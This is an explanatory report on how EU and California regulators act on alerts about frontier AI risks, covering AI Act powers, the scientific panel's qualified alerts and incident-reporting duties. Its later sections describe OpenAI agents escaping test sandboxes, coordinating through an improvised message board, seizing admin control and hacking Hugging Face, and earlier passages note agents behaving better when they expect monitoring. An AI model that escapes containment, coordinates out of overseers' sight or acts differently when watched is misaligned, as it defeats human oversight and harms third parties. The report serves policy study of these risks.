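# How regulators can act on alerts about risks from frontier AI systems

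## Kinds of alert and kinds of regulatory power

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It can write, program, analyse documents and carry out long tasks with software tools, and other companies build products on it. Laws usually identify such models by the computing power used to train them. The European Union's main AI law, the AI Act, has a category for them called general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model belongs in this category if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Computing power is only a proxy for ability. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the Act defines the category by capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Systemic risks are those that could significantly affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society,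 and that could spread at scale through products built on the model.

A model's developer is the company that builds it and offers it to others (EU law says "provider"). In the EU, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models. In California, developers send reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) under a state law, SB 53. Neither body builds frontier models, so both rely heavily on what other people tell them. An alert is any information that reaches a regulator and suggests that a model is dangerous or that its developer is breaking the law.

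Most of that information starts with the developers. Outsiders learn about developers' practices mostly from the developers' own disclosures, voluntary or required, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that AI regulators lack the access that regulators of older industries have. US nuclear inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time, and drug companies hand over trial plans and results before and during testing. Outsiders know least about models that a company uses only internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public version has, because no customers complain about them and no outside researchers probe them. Kwon and Casper also describe a circular problem, in which a regulator can demand information only from a company that the law covers, but needs information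 that the company holds, such as training compute and capabilities, to determine whether the law covers it.

### Where alerts come from

A developer usually knows first when its own model has caused trouble, because it has the logs, so developers' incident reports are the most direct kind of alert. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook for complying with the AI Act, extends incident reporting to a model's whole life, including the time before release, so reports can concern models that nobody outside the company has used. There is evidence from medical devices that legal duties to report produce reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that manufacturers, who are legally required to report, submit 90 percent of the reports in a central device database of the US Food and Drug Administration.

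The weakness is that the developer also decides, at least at first, whether an event meets the reporting threshold, the legal test for having to report it. Wei and Heim give two precedents for companies using this kind of discretion to avoid disclosure. When US road safety rules were unclear about which defect documents carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they concerned safety, and one later recalled cars for the problems investigators had identified. Where state data breach laws exempted encrypted data, companies did not disclose breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1 percent in states that closed this loophole. A regulator who receives an honest report still learns little about the months of ordinary operation that led up to the failure.

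Evaluation results can arrive before any harm occurs. An evaluation is a structured test, run by the developer or an outside tester, of what a model can do or tends to do. Companies that follow the Code must assess at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, and harmful manipulation. They must also test models with the tools and software they would have in practice, since a model that answers single questions harmlessly may behave differently when it can take a long series of actions. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that some problems appear only in real use, and *Regulating AI Agents* cites research in which AI agents behaved well when they expected monitoring and differently when they did not. A good result is therefore weaker evidence than a bad one. Regulators may also lack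 the underlying data. Kwon and Casper observe that California and New York require summaries about risks from internal use. A regulator cannot check these summaries against results it does not have.

Employees can fill some of that gap, because they know what the summary left out. The best data on whistleblowers come from other industries. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases from 1978 to 2020, drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers were insiders, and at least two thirds first spoke up within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Half of the first tips stayed inside the organisation, but by the last tip, more than 80 percent had gone to someone outside. Between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. The sample contains only famous cases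 in which the tip succeeded, so it cannot show how many people noticed something and kept silent, or spoke up without success. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, existing legal protections tend to cover only certain subjects and only employees who use the established channels. An engineer who reports something dangerous but lawful may therefore have no protection.

Outside researchers and the public see how a model behaves in the world, across more uses than any company can test, but they cannot see what stays inside the company. Researchers who deliberately attack a system may find flaws that its developer missed. Ordinary users notice harm but seldom tell the government: in a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product went to the retailer or service provider 81 percent of the time and to a public agency 10 percent. To make reporting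 to it easier, the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on others' models, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Alerts can also come from official expert panels, mainly the EU's scientific panel. Its 60 independent experts advise the AI Office and may send it a qualified alert, a reasoned warning that can lead to an investigation. To send one, the panel needs reason to suspect a "concrete and identifiable risk" at EU level (Recital 163, in Mishcon de Reya's online copy of the Act). Its advantage is probably judgement more than speed, since its members can combine findings about several developers that would each look minor alone. It has to go through the Commission to see a developer's documents, so it shares many of the regulator's gaps in information.

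These channels overlap, which is useful. In US aviation, air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of reports of collisions with wildlife and added details to another 7 percent that others had filed, according to a study that Wei and Heim cite. For a similar reason, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed running mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting of AI incidents side by side.

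### Incident, near miss and hazard

Alerts also differ in how far a danger has progressed. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as a model with a known ability to break into computer networks. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. An incident, in the narrow sense, is an event that caused harm.

Official and academic sources do not use "incident" and "hazard" consistently. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the OECD (Perset and Aranda, 2024), limits "incident" to actual harm and classes near misses as hazards. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents, because something happened, and reserve "hazard" for the underlying condition. A law that requires reports only of "incidents" in the OECD's sense would therefore not cover near misses.

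Near misses could be most of the evidence. In one hospital study in Wei and Heim's review, 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm. By another estimate, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Nobody has comparable figures for AI, and a threshold low enough to catch every near miss might bring a small agency more reports than it can handle. Aviation solved part of the problem of collecting these reports with a voluntary system run by NASA, which has no power over airlines, and with strict limits on using the reports for punishment. The system has collected more than two million reports since 1975. A similar system for US railways, also run by NASA, attracted 23 of about 800 companies.

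Even with these definitions, real events are hard to classify. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but didn't steal customer data. In *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, the OECD's automated monitor classed this as an incident because it counted the intrusion itself as harm, but someone concerned mainly with customer data would call it a near miss.

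### What a regulator can do

The mildest step a regulator can take is to question a developer informally, and the developer can answer as fully or as vaguely as it likes. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the AI Office had to work this way for frontier models until 2 August 2026.

An information request is a formal demand for documents or answers, with a penalty for refusing or misleading. The AI Office sent its first ones on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, who represents developers before it. The Office sent requests about the Hugging Face breach and a set of intrusions by an Anthropic model after finding that OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting.

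The next power is for the regulator to evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. The regulator then does not have to rely on the developer's account of its own tests, and the evaluation may involve access to the source code. Evaluation requires people with the right skills, but Christoph describes the AI Office's unit for the most capable models as small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller.

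If the regulator finds a danger, it can issue a mitigation order, which requires the developer to reduce a particular risk, for instance by adding safeguards or limiting who can use a capability. Fines are meant to punish and deter, but a developer can pay one and keep running the model unchanged.

The strongest powers are restriction, withdrawal and recall. Restriction limits the supply of a model, withdrawal stops further supply, and recall takes back or disables what customers already have. Recall is technically simple when the model runs on the developer's own servers, but it may be close to impossible when anyone could download the model's weights (the numbers that make it work). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said publicly in September 2026 that the Commission could use these powers "in extreme cases and where necessary" (AFP dispatch, reported in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern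 mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The order is rough, because a large developer might prefer a fine to losing the European market for a month, while a small one might not survive the fine. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups ask the EU to use the full range of steps, from evaluations to market removal and fines.

### Breach and danger

These powers differ in severity and in what a regulator must show to use them. Some require proof that a developer broke the law, while others require evidence that a model is dangerous, whether or not anyone broke a rule.

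Fines are the clearest example of a power that depends on a breach. Article 101 of the Act, in the European Commission's current text, allows the Commission to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, but only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission must first share its preliminary findings with the developer and hear the developer's side.

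Under Article 93, in the same Commission text, a mitigation order requires no infringement, only an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. The Act separates danger from infringement even more clearly for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that depends largely on what a system is for. Under the Commission's text of Article 82, if such a system complies with the law but still endangers health, safety or rights, the national authority "shall" require the operator to remove the risk. For general-purpose models, the text uses "may", which makes action discretionary. The only test given for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a general-purpose model is that the measure be "necessary and appropriate", so it is arguable whether there must first be a breach, a danger or both.

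The two kinds of power overlap when a developer refuses to cooperate. Ignoring a mitigation order is itself a breach. So is refusing an information request, even though the regulator did not have to prove wrongdoing or danger before sending it.

There are good reasons to require a breach before a regulator can act, since developers can know in advance what to avoid and a court can compare conduct with a rule. But legislators write rules before they know what the next models can do, and a near miss may not break any of them. Powers based on danger suit such cases better, although they leave more to the regulator's judgement when the evidence is thin. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes the underlying difficulty as an evidence dilemma, in which acting too early can entrench policies that do not work and acting late can leave people exposed to serious risks.

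### From promises to law

Most of the law behind these powers is recent. In 2023 and 2024, leading developers promised governments that they would test their models and publish safety policies, but regulators had no direct way to enforce those promises. By Wei and Heim's count, only China and the EU had adopted duties to report incidents involving general-purpose AI as of July 2025. The EU's obligations for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, California's governor signed SB 53 that September, and New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December. SB 53 came into force in January 2026, and Illinois also used it as a model. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. The new system still includes voluntary commitments. No developer has to sign the EU's Code of Practice, but one that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding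 parts of the AI Act.

These laws are new, so few cases have finished, and those that have involve different authorities, harms and kinds of evidence. We can compare them by asking who raised the alert, what legal threshold it had to meet, what the regulator could then do, how long the alert took to reach the regulator, and how long the regulator took to act on it.

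## The European Union's qualified alert and the powers that follow it

When the scientific panel sends a qualified alert, the AI Office has two weeks to decide what to do. The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, as it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). According to the Commission's page on the panel, most members work at universities, and the others come from public bodies, independent research or civil society. They serve in a personal capacity for two years. No member may work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

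### Grounds and contents

The European Commission's text of *Article 90* allows an alert when there is reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions in Article 51 of the AI Act and so belongs in the systemic-risk category.

Suspicion is a low standard, and the panel does not have to show that the developer broke a rule. The requirement that the risk be "concrete" and "identifiable" is harder to meet. A general worry that models are getting better at hacking would probably not be enough, but test results showing that a named model broke into software used by hospitals across Europe probably would be.

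An alert on the Article 51 ground can affect which rules apply to a model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), a model below the computing threshold can still belong in the category if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission considers factors such as the model's size, the amount of training data and the number of registered users. If a developer trained a very efficient model with slightly less computing power than the threshold, an alert could lead the Commission to designate the model. The developer would then have to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and meet cybersecurity requirements.

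The alert can be short. The panel has to give the developer's point of contact, describe the facts and explain its reasons, and it can add anything else it considers relevant, including information it gathered itself. Article 90 doesn't require evidence from inside the company, so published research or a test that panel members ran on the public version of a model could be enough.

### How the panel adopts an alert

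*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the voting rules. Panel members can start preparing an alert at any time, without a request from the AI Office. To send it, they need a simple majority of the whole panel, which is 31 of the 60 members. The Commission set this requirement because an alert could have serious implications for a developer.

Collecting that many votes could be difficult because the panel's members have other jobs. Voting by silence, in which a proposal passes unless members object in time, could help, and the panel's rules of procedure may allow it. Pay may be another obstacle. The regulation provides for paying members for tasks that the AI Office requests, so those who investigate a model on their own initiative are apparently unpaid.

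The panel can gather evidence at a hearing if at least three members want one, but it must publish who took part and what it concluded. At least a third of the members, 20 people, must authorise a rapporteur from among them to ask the AI Office for a developer's confidential documents, and the rapporteur must show that the panel could not do its task otherwise. The AI Office has two weeks to answer, and may refuse. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and the contributors working on the same task, normally two, may read what the developer sends. This protects trade secrets, but it means 31 members might have to approve an alert when only three of them have seen the best evidence for it, and the rest would largely have to trust those three.

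### Two weeks at the AI Office

Once it has a complete alert, the AI Office must decide within two weeks whether to use any of its powers under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act. If it decides not to, it must close the alert. Sending the developer a list of questions is enough to meet the deadline, so the deadline doesn't limit how long the danger can last.

The Office can also pause the deadline by asking the panel for more information at any time before it decides. The alert does not count as complete until the panel has supplied that information. The European Commission's panel regulation sets no limit on the number of such requests and no consequence for missing the deadline.

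If the Office decides to act, it must first inform the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states. A rapporteur and two contributors from the panel then advise the Commission on the measures. If the Office closes the alert, the regulation does not require it to explain why, even though it must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for documents or a national authority's request for the panel's help. The Commission must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except for confidential material, but the regulation does not explicitly require anyone to publish alerts, so the public might never hear of one that the Office closed.

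### Questions and access

Under *Article 88*, only the Commission can enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, although national authorities may ask it to use its powers. The AI Office enforces the rules on the Commission's behalf.

An information request has the easiest test to meet. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 91*, the Commission can demand the documentation that the Act requires developers to keep, and any further information it needs to assess whether the developer complies. Since developers of systemic-risk models must legally assess and reduce systemic risks, almost any question about a danger is also a question about compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, the information it wants, the deadline, and the fines for wrong or misleading answers. The Act does not set a fixed period for the reply. A developer's lawyers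 may answer, but the developer remains responsible for what they write.

The European Commission's text of *Article 92* requires the AI Office to consult the Board before evaluating a model, and allows evaluations for two purposes. The Office can check compliance, but only if the information it has gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also investigate a systemic risk at EU level, "in particular following a qualified alert", without sending questions first. This is the main legal advantage of a qualified alert over a newspaper story or a complaint, although the words "in particular" allow the Office to investigate without one.

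As the rules are worded, the panel can send an alert about any general-purpose model, but the Office can investigate systemic risks only in models in the systemic-risk category. If a dangerous model is outside that category, the Commission would have to either designate it first or use the slower route through compliance.

Evaluators have extensive access, at least on paper. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the European Commission adopted two weeks before its powers began, access can include the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure it runs on, and can extend to anything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging, so that the company cannot record what the evaluators do. A developer who saw the tests could prepare the model for the next round. The Commission must set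 a time limit for access in each case.

The Commission may send outside experts, and can appoint members of the scientific panel without an open call. When judging an expert's independence, it must consider the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. This rule is sensible, but it may count against some of the most experienced testers, who often work for the companies whose models they test.

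### Measures against a model

Article 93 contains the strongest powers. It allows mitigation orders, restriction, withdrawal and recall. It also allows orders requiring a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the duty of foreign developers to appoint a representative in the EU.

Compliance orders do not cover Article 55, which sets out the extra duties for systemic-risk models. If a developer has not properly assessed the risk that its model will help people build weapons, the Commission apparently cannot use a compliance order to require a proper assessment. The Commission would instead have to evaluate the model and order mitigation, go straight to restriction or withdrawal, or fine the developer for the infringement.

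Surprisingly, the Commission needs an evaluation before it can demand a new safeguard, but the text sets no such condition for a recall. This does not permit a recall on suspicion alone, because any measure must still be necessary and appropriate. A developer would also challenge the recall in court.

Recital 164, in Springlex's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* (2024), lists withdrawal and recall among the ways to enforce developers' obligations. This supports the view that withdrawal or recall requires a prior breach, although a recital only helps to interpret the law.

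The Commission can fine a developer that refuses its demands, but it cannot switch a model off. The developer can avoid a formal measure by offering commitments during what the Act calls a structured dialogue. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their conduct without any finding that they broke the law.

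The European Commission's procedural regulation of July 2026 provides a faster route for emergencies. The Commission can order interim measures, which may include keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. However, it cannot use this route against a dangerous model whose developer has followed every rule.

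### The developer's rights, and fines

Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. The authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the developer how to challenge it. It must also give the developer at least ten working days to be heard before it takes the measure, unless the matter is too urgent, in which case the hearing comes afterwards.

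The developer has more detailed rights when the Commission wants to impose a fine. It has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It can see the documents the findings mention, with business secrets blacked out, while its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file without redactions. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

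The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, so the fixed amount matters only for companies with a turnover below 500 million euros. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3 percent at more than 9 billion euros. Christoph also gives a lower ceiling of 1 percent for developers who withhold information or access, but in the European Commission's text of Article 101, the same ceiling applies to breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer an information request properly, refusing access for an evaluation, and ignoring a measure under Article 93. When it sets the amount, the Commission has to consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the developer has made. It has five years to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court.

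### From alert to recall: a hypothetical case

Suppose that in January 2027 two university laboratories find that a frontier model on sale in the EU can guide an amateur through an attack on the control systems of a power grid. The scientific panel takes up the matter, and the case goes as far as a recall. The dates below are invented and fairly optimistic.

| Date in 2027 | Step | Legal deadline |
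|---|---|---|
| 1 February | At least 31 panel members vote for an alert, and the panel sends it | None |
| 8 February | The AI Office asks for the laboratories' raw results | None, as long as the Office has not yet decided |
| 15 February | The panel supplies the results, which completes the alert | None |
| 1 March | After consulting the Board, the AI Office decides to evaluate the model | Two weeks from the complete alert |
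| 8 March | The Commission demands access to the model by 22 March | None for the demand; the Commission chooses the date for access |
| 31 May | The evaluators finish their work | None |
| 7 June to 5 July | In a structured dialogue, the developer offers commitments that the Commission finds too weak | None, and the dialogue is optional |
| 6 July | The Commission tells the developer that it intends to demand a recall | None |
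| 20 July | The developer's time to respond runs out | At least ten working days, except in urgent cases |
| 22 July | The Commission demands the recall | None |

The whole case takes 171 days. The law sets a maximum length only for the AI Office's two-week decision. The ten working days are a minimum, which protects the developer and makes the case longer. The rest depends on how fast the Commission and its evaluators work, and on dates the Commission chooses.

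The process could go faster if the developer had also skipped a risk assessment that the Act requires, because the Commission could then order interim measures in February and keep the model off the market while it investigated. It could also go much more slowly, for instance if the developer disputed the scope of access. If the developer ignored the demand of 22 July, the Commission would have to start proceedings for a fine. It would issue preliminary findings and give the developer at least another 21 days to reply, and it would have no deadline for its decision.

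### The Commission may act, and need not

After an alert, the Commission "may" use its powers. Even a unanimous panel with excellent evidence cannot oblige it to send a single question.

One argument for this freedom is that an alert needs only a suspicion. If every alert automatically led to an investigation, 31 unelected experts could occupy a small office for months, perhaps with the wrong model, and knowing this might make them hesitate to send an early warning. Another argument is that informal agreement can be faster. A developer that agrees in a meeting to disable a dangerous function may do so months before the Commission could have ordered it.

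Christoph cites the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, as a precedent. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law starting to apply, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. None of these early cases led to a fine in the first year, but by Christoph's account platforms began to take the law more seriously. This is good evidence that a regulator can get results without fines, but it doesn't support leaving the powers unused, because the platforms were reacting to formal proceedings.

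The case against discretion is that officials could close an alert for reasons unrelated to the model, because the Commission also negotiates on trade and diplomacy with the governments of the countries where most frontier developers are based. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her commissioners had yet to decide whether to step up AI regulation, given the possible downsides if other countries did not follow. In July 2026, think tanks, members of the European Parliament and dozens of AI experts urged the AI Office in an open letter to use its powers as soon as concerns arise, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026).

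The arguments for discretion are fairly convincing for the choice of measure, but much weaker for closing an alert without an explanation. If the Office had to give the panel written reasons, it would have to write a few pages per alert but could still choose its response. The panel could then correct a misunderstanding or come back with better evidence.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

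So far the Office has mostly relied on talks and requests. Shortly before its powers began on 2 August, the European Commission called technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, an answer on its help site. In these dialogues, the Office and a developer discuss how the developer assesses and reduces risks. The formal powers were for cases where the dialogues were not sufficient. The powers do not yet apply to every model, because developers of models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes on its blog, WSGR Data Advisor.

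The Office titled its first formal requests, dated 24 August, "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. More than 30 developers received one, according to Cornelißen. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said one strand covered safety and security and another covered copyright and transparency. Developers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests dealt with external evaluation, how developers monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

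Cornelißen adds, citing the news agency Agence Europe, that the Office sent most of the August requests to companies with which it was not yet in informal contact. The Office was thus using a formal power partly to make contact. This fits the Commission's guidelines, under which companies that have not signed the Code of Practice can expect less trust and more questions than those that have.

With OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, talks came first. In September the Commission would not say whether either company had received a formal request. On 9 October dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both about cyberattacks by their models. The report came about eleven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach and almost ten weeks after the Office gained its powers. According to Uuk, the Commission asked both companies for more information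 in November, including a response to reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Office's new complaint channels are open to different groups. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), any person or company can use the complaint tool, but only about AI systems that the Office supervises. The channel for complaints about the underlying models is for companies that build products on them, and the whistleblower tool is for people who work with a developer. An independent researcher who finds a dangerous flaw in a model does not clearly qualify for any of these channels, and might do better to write to a member of the scientific panel.

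Staffing seriously limits all of this. The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people in July, according to The Next Web, and the New York Times put it at about 40 in late September. In May, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission that the Office had too few resources for its tasks. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, Christoph reports. Forty people can read the answers from 30 developers, but they would have trouble running several evaluations at once with the access to weights and infrastructure that the July regulation allows.

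Before August, the Office also could not compel access to models, and it and its outside evaluators had struggled to get into some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Cornelißen reports that by 10 September ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. But ENISA is separate from the AI Office, which is responsible for evaluations under Article 92.

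The scientific panel was still getting started. It held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping their developers' control and met in person for the first time on 23 November. The European Commission reports in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* that members spent the afternoon scoping their first projects, on subjects such as cyber risk, manipulation and loss of control. Since October, they had also contributed questions to the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had to list every case in which a model had broken out of containment, say whether it had affected the EU, and explain what they had changed afterwards.

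By early December 2026 there was no public record of any qualified alert or of any formal evaluation under Article 92. The Commission mentioned neither in its account of the November meeting, and the civil society groups behind that month's open letter were still urging it to move from information requests to evaluations. The AI Office could have received an alert and closed it without telling anyone, but a panel that was choosing its first projects in late November had probably not sent one. An alert about the summer's incidents would have added little, because the Office already knew about them and panel members could put their questions to the companies through the Office's information requests. The procedure is likely to matter more for dangers that developers have not disclosed and journalists have not found.

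## The Hugging Face breach and the EU duty to report serious incidents

OpenAI told the European Commission before it told the public that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Commission officials said in a news report on Euronext's website. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act required the company to notify the Commission. The Act's duties mainly concern models on the market, but the break-in happened during an internal test, and OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of it.

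### What each company knew

Most of what is known about the weeks before the breach comes from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Outside advisers checked its key findings, but it is still an account by the company responsible.

The models were running as agents, copies of a model that use software tools to work through a task. OpenAI kept them in sandboxes, closed test environments meant to cut them off from the internet and usually from each other. On 12 May, during training, one agent left a note in an internal software service asking other agents for a missing file. More notes followed, and the service became an unplanned message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this at about the same time.

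On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scanning to a test of hacking ability and found that the agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the service had crashed, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, fixed the flaws they had found and restarted the tests two days later. According to OpenAI, the leaders of this response did not know about the message board, even though other employees had seen it twice.

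Agents were back on the internet by 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's platform, looking for answers to the hacking test.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself that week. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack and that the company did not know which model was behind it. Hugging Face had also informed law enforcement. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data.

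OpenAI started to suspect its own models only after another internal alarm on 19 July. The following day, its investigators found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July.

In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) correctly wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but Hugging Face had disclosed the attack five days earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that some early signals should have led to a faster response. It also estimates that the company's system for monitoring models' written reasoning, which it had not used on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be generous, since OpenAI improved its monitoring with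 hindsight. Anselm Küsters of the think tank cep doubts that such monitoring offers much practical protection. His *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* argues that finding a warning sign in one run afterwards is much easier than raising a useful alarm across millions of runs as they happen.

### How large the breach was

Published figures differ because they measure different things. In its technical timeline, Hugging Face said the attacker was inside its systems for about two and a half days. It also recovered records of about 17,600 actions the attacker took between 9 and 13 July. Most of those actions failed, according to Fortune (2026).

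METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour together with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR found that about 700 agents attacked the platform over six days and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) points out that these figures cover 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI defined as part of the incident. They therefore leave out the message board of May and June.

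OpenAI has given the most detailed figures on the damage. Agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took a private file from a user's account, so early reports that no customer data was stolen were wrong, or at least incomplete.

### The duty and its deadlines

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They must report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. This duty had applied for almost a year when the breach happened, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for ignoring it.

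The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident. It covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

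All of these are actual harms, so a near miss does not qualify. If an agent escapes a sandbox, browses the internet and does no damage, the developer apparently doesn't have to report it. It is also easy to dispute whether an incident qualifies, because the Act doesn't say how much property damage counts as serious.

The Code of Practice adds deadlines, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* summarises. These deadlines bind only developers that have signed the Code, as OpenAI has. The last column of the table below shows how they apply to the breach.

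| Outcome | First report due within | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | No sign of this |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days | Fits well |
| A person's death | 10 days | No |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | Arguable, because of the private data and the damaged servers |

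Unlike the Act's definition, the Code explicitly mentions cybersecurity breaches. A cyberattack that fits the five-day category might therefore fall outside the Act's definition, unless it also caused serious harm to property or broke rules such as those on personal data. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists. It is uncertain whether that amounts to serious harm to property, but one could reasonably argue that it does.

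A developer's first report must give the dates of the incident, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved and the available evidence. The developer must also explain what it has done in response and what it recommends the authorities do. It only has to report what it knows at that point. It must then send updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report adds an analysis of the causes and any related patterns, which can include data on near misses.

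In November 2025 the Commission published a template for these reports and said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this with EU data protection law, under which reporting a breach does not automatically lead to a penalty. It adds that it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice.

If the five days ran from 20 July, when OpenAI connected its models to the attack, the first report was due by 25 July. OpenAI informed the Commission before 21 July, so it met that deadline if its notice counts as a report. The officials said only that OpenAI had informed them "bilaterally", which could mean a completed template, a phone call or something in between.

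OpenAI may have had to report an earlier event. On 5 July its responders already knew that agents had taken over part of the company's own infrastructure. If that was a serious cybersecurity breach, a report was due by 10 July, the day before agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. The AI Office could hardly have prevented the attack with one day's notice and no enforcement powers. But having to describe the takeover to a regulator might have led OpenAI to look more closely at its records, including the message board, before restarting the tests.

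### Whether the duty covers an unreleased model

Küsters concludes that the breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules because OpenAI was testing an unreleased model internally. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the reporting duty in Article 55(1)(c) applies to developers whose models are already on the market.

The Act's definitions support this reading. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site about how the law treats unreleased models, examines them. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A provider is a company that places a model on the market, meaning that it supplies the model in the EU for the first time. A model that its developer never intends to sell may therefore never fall under the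 reporting duty, however dangerous it is.

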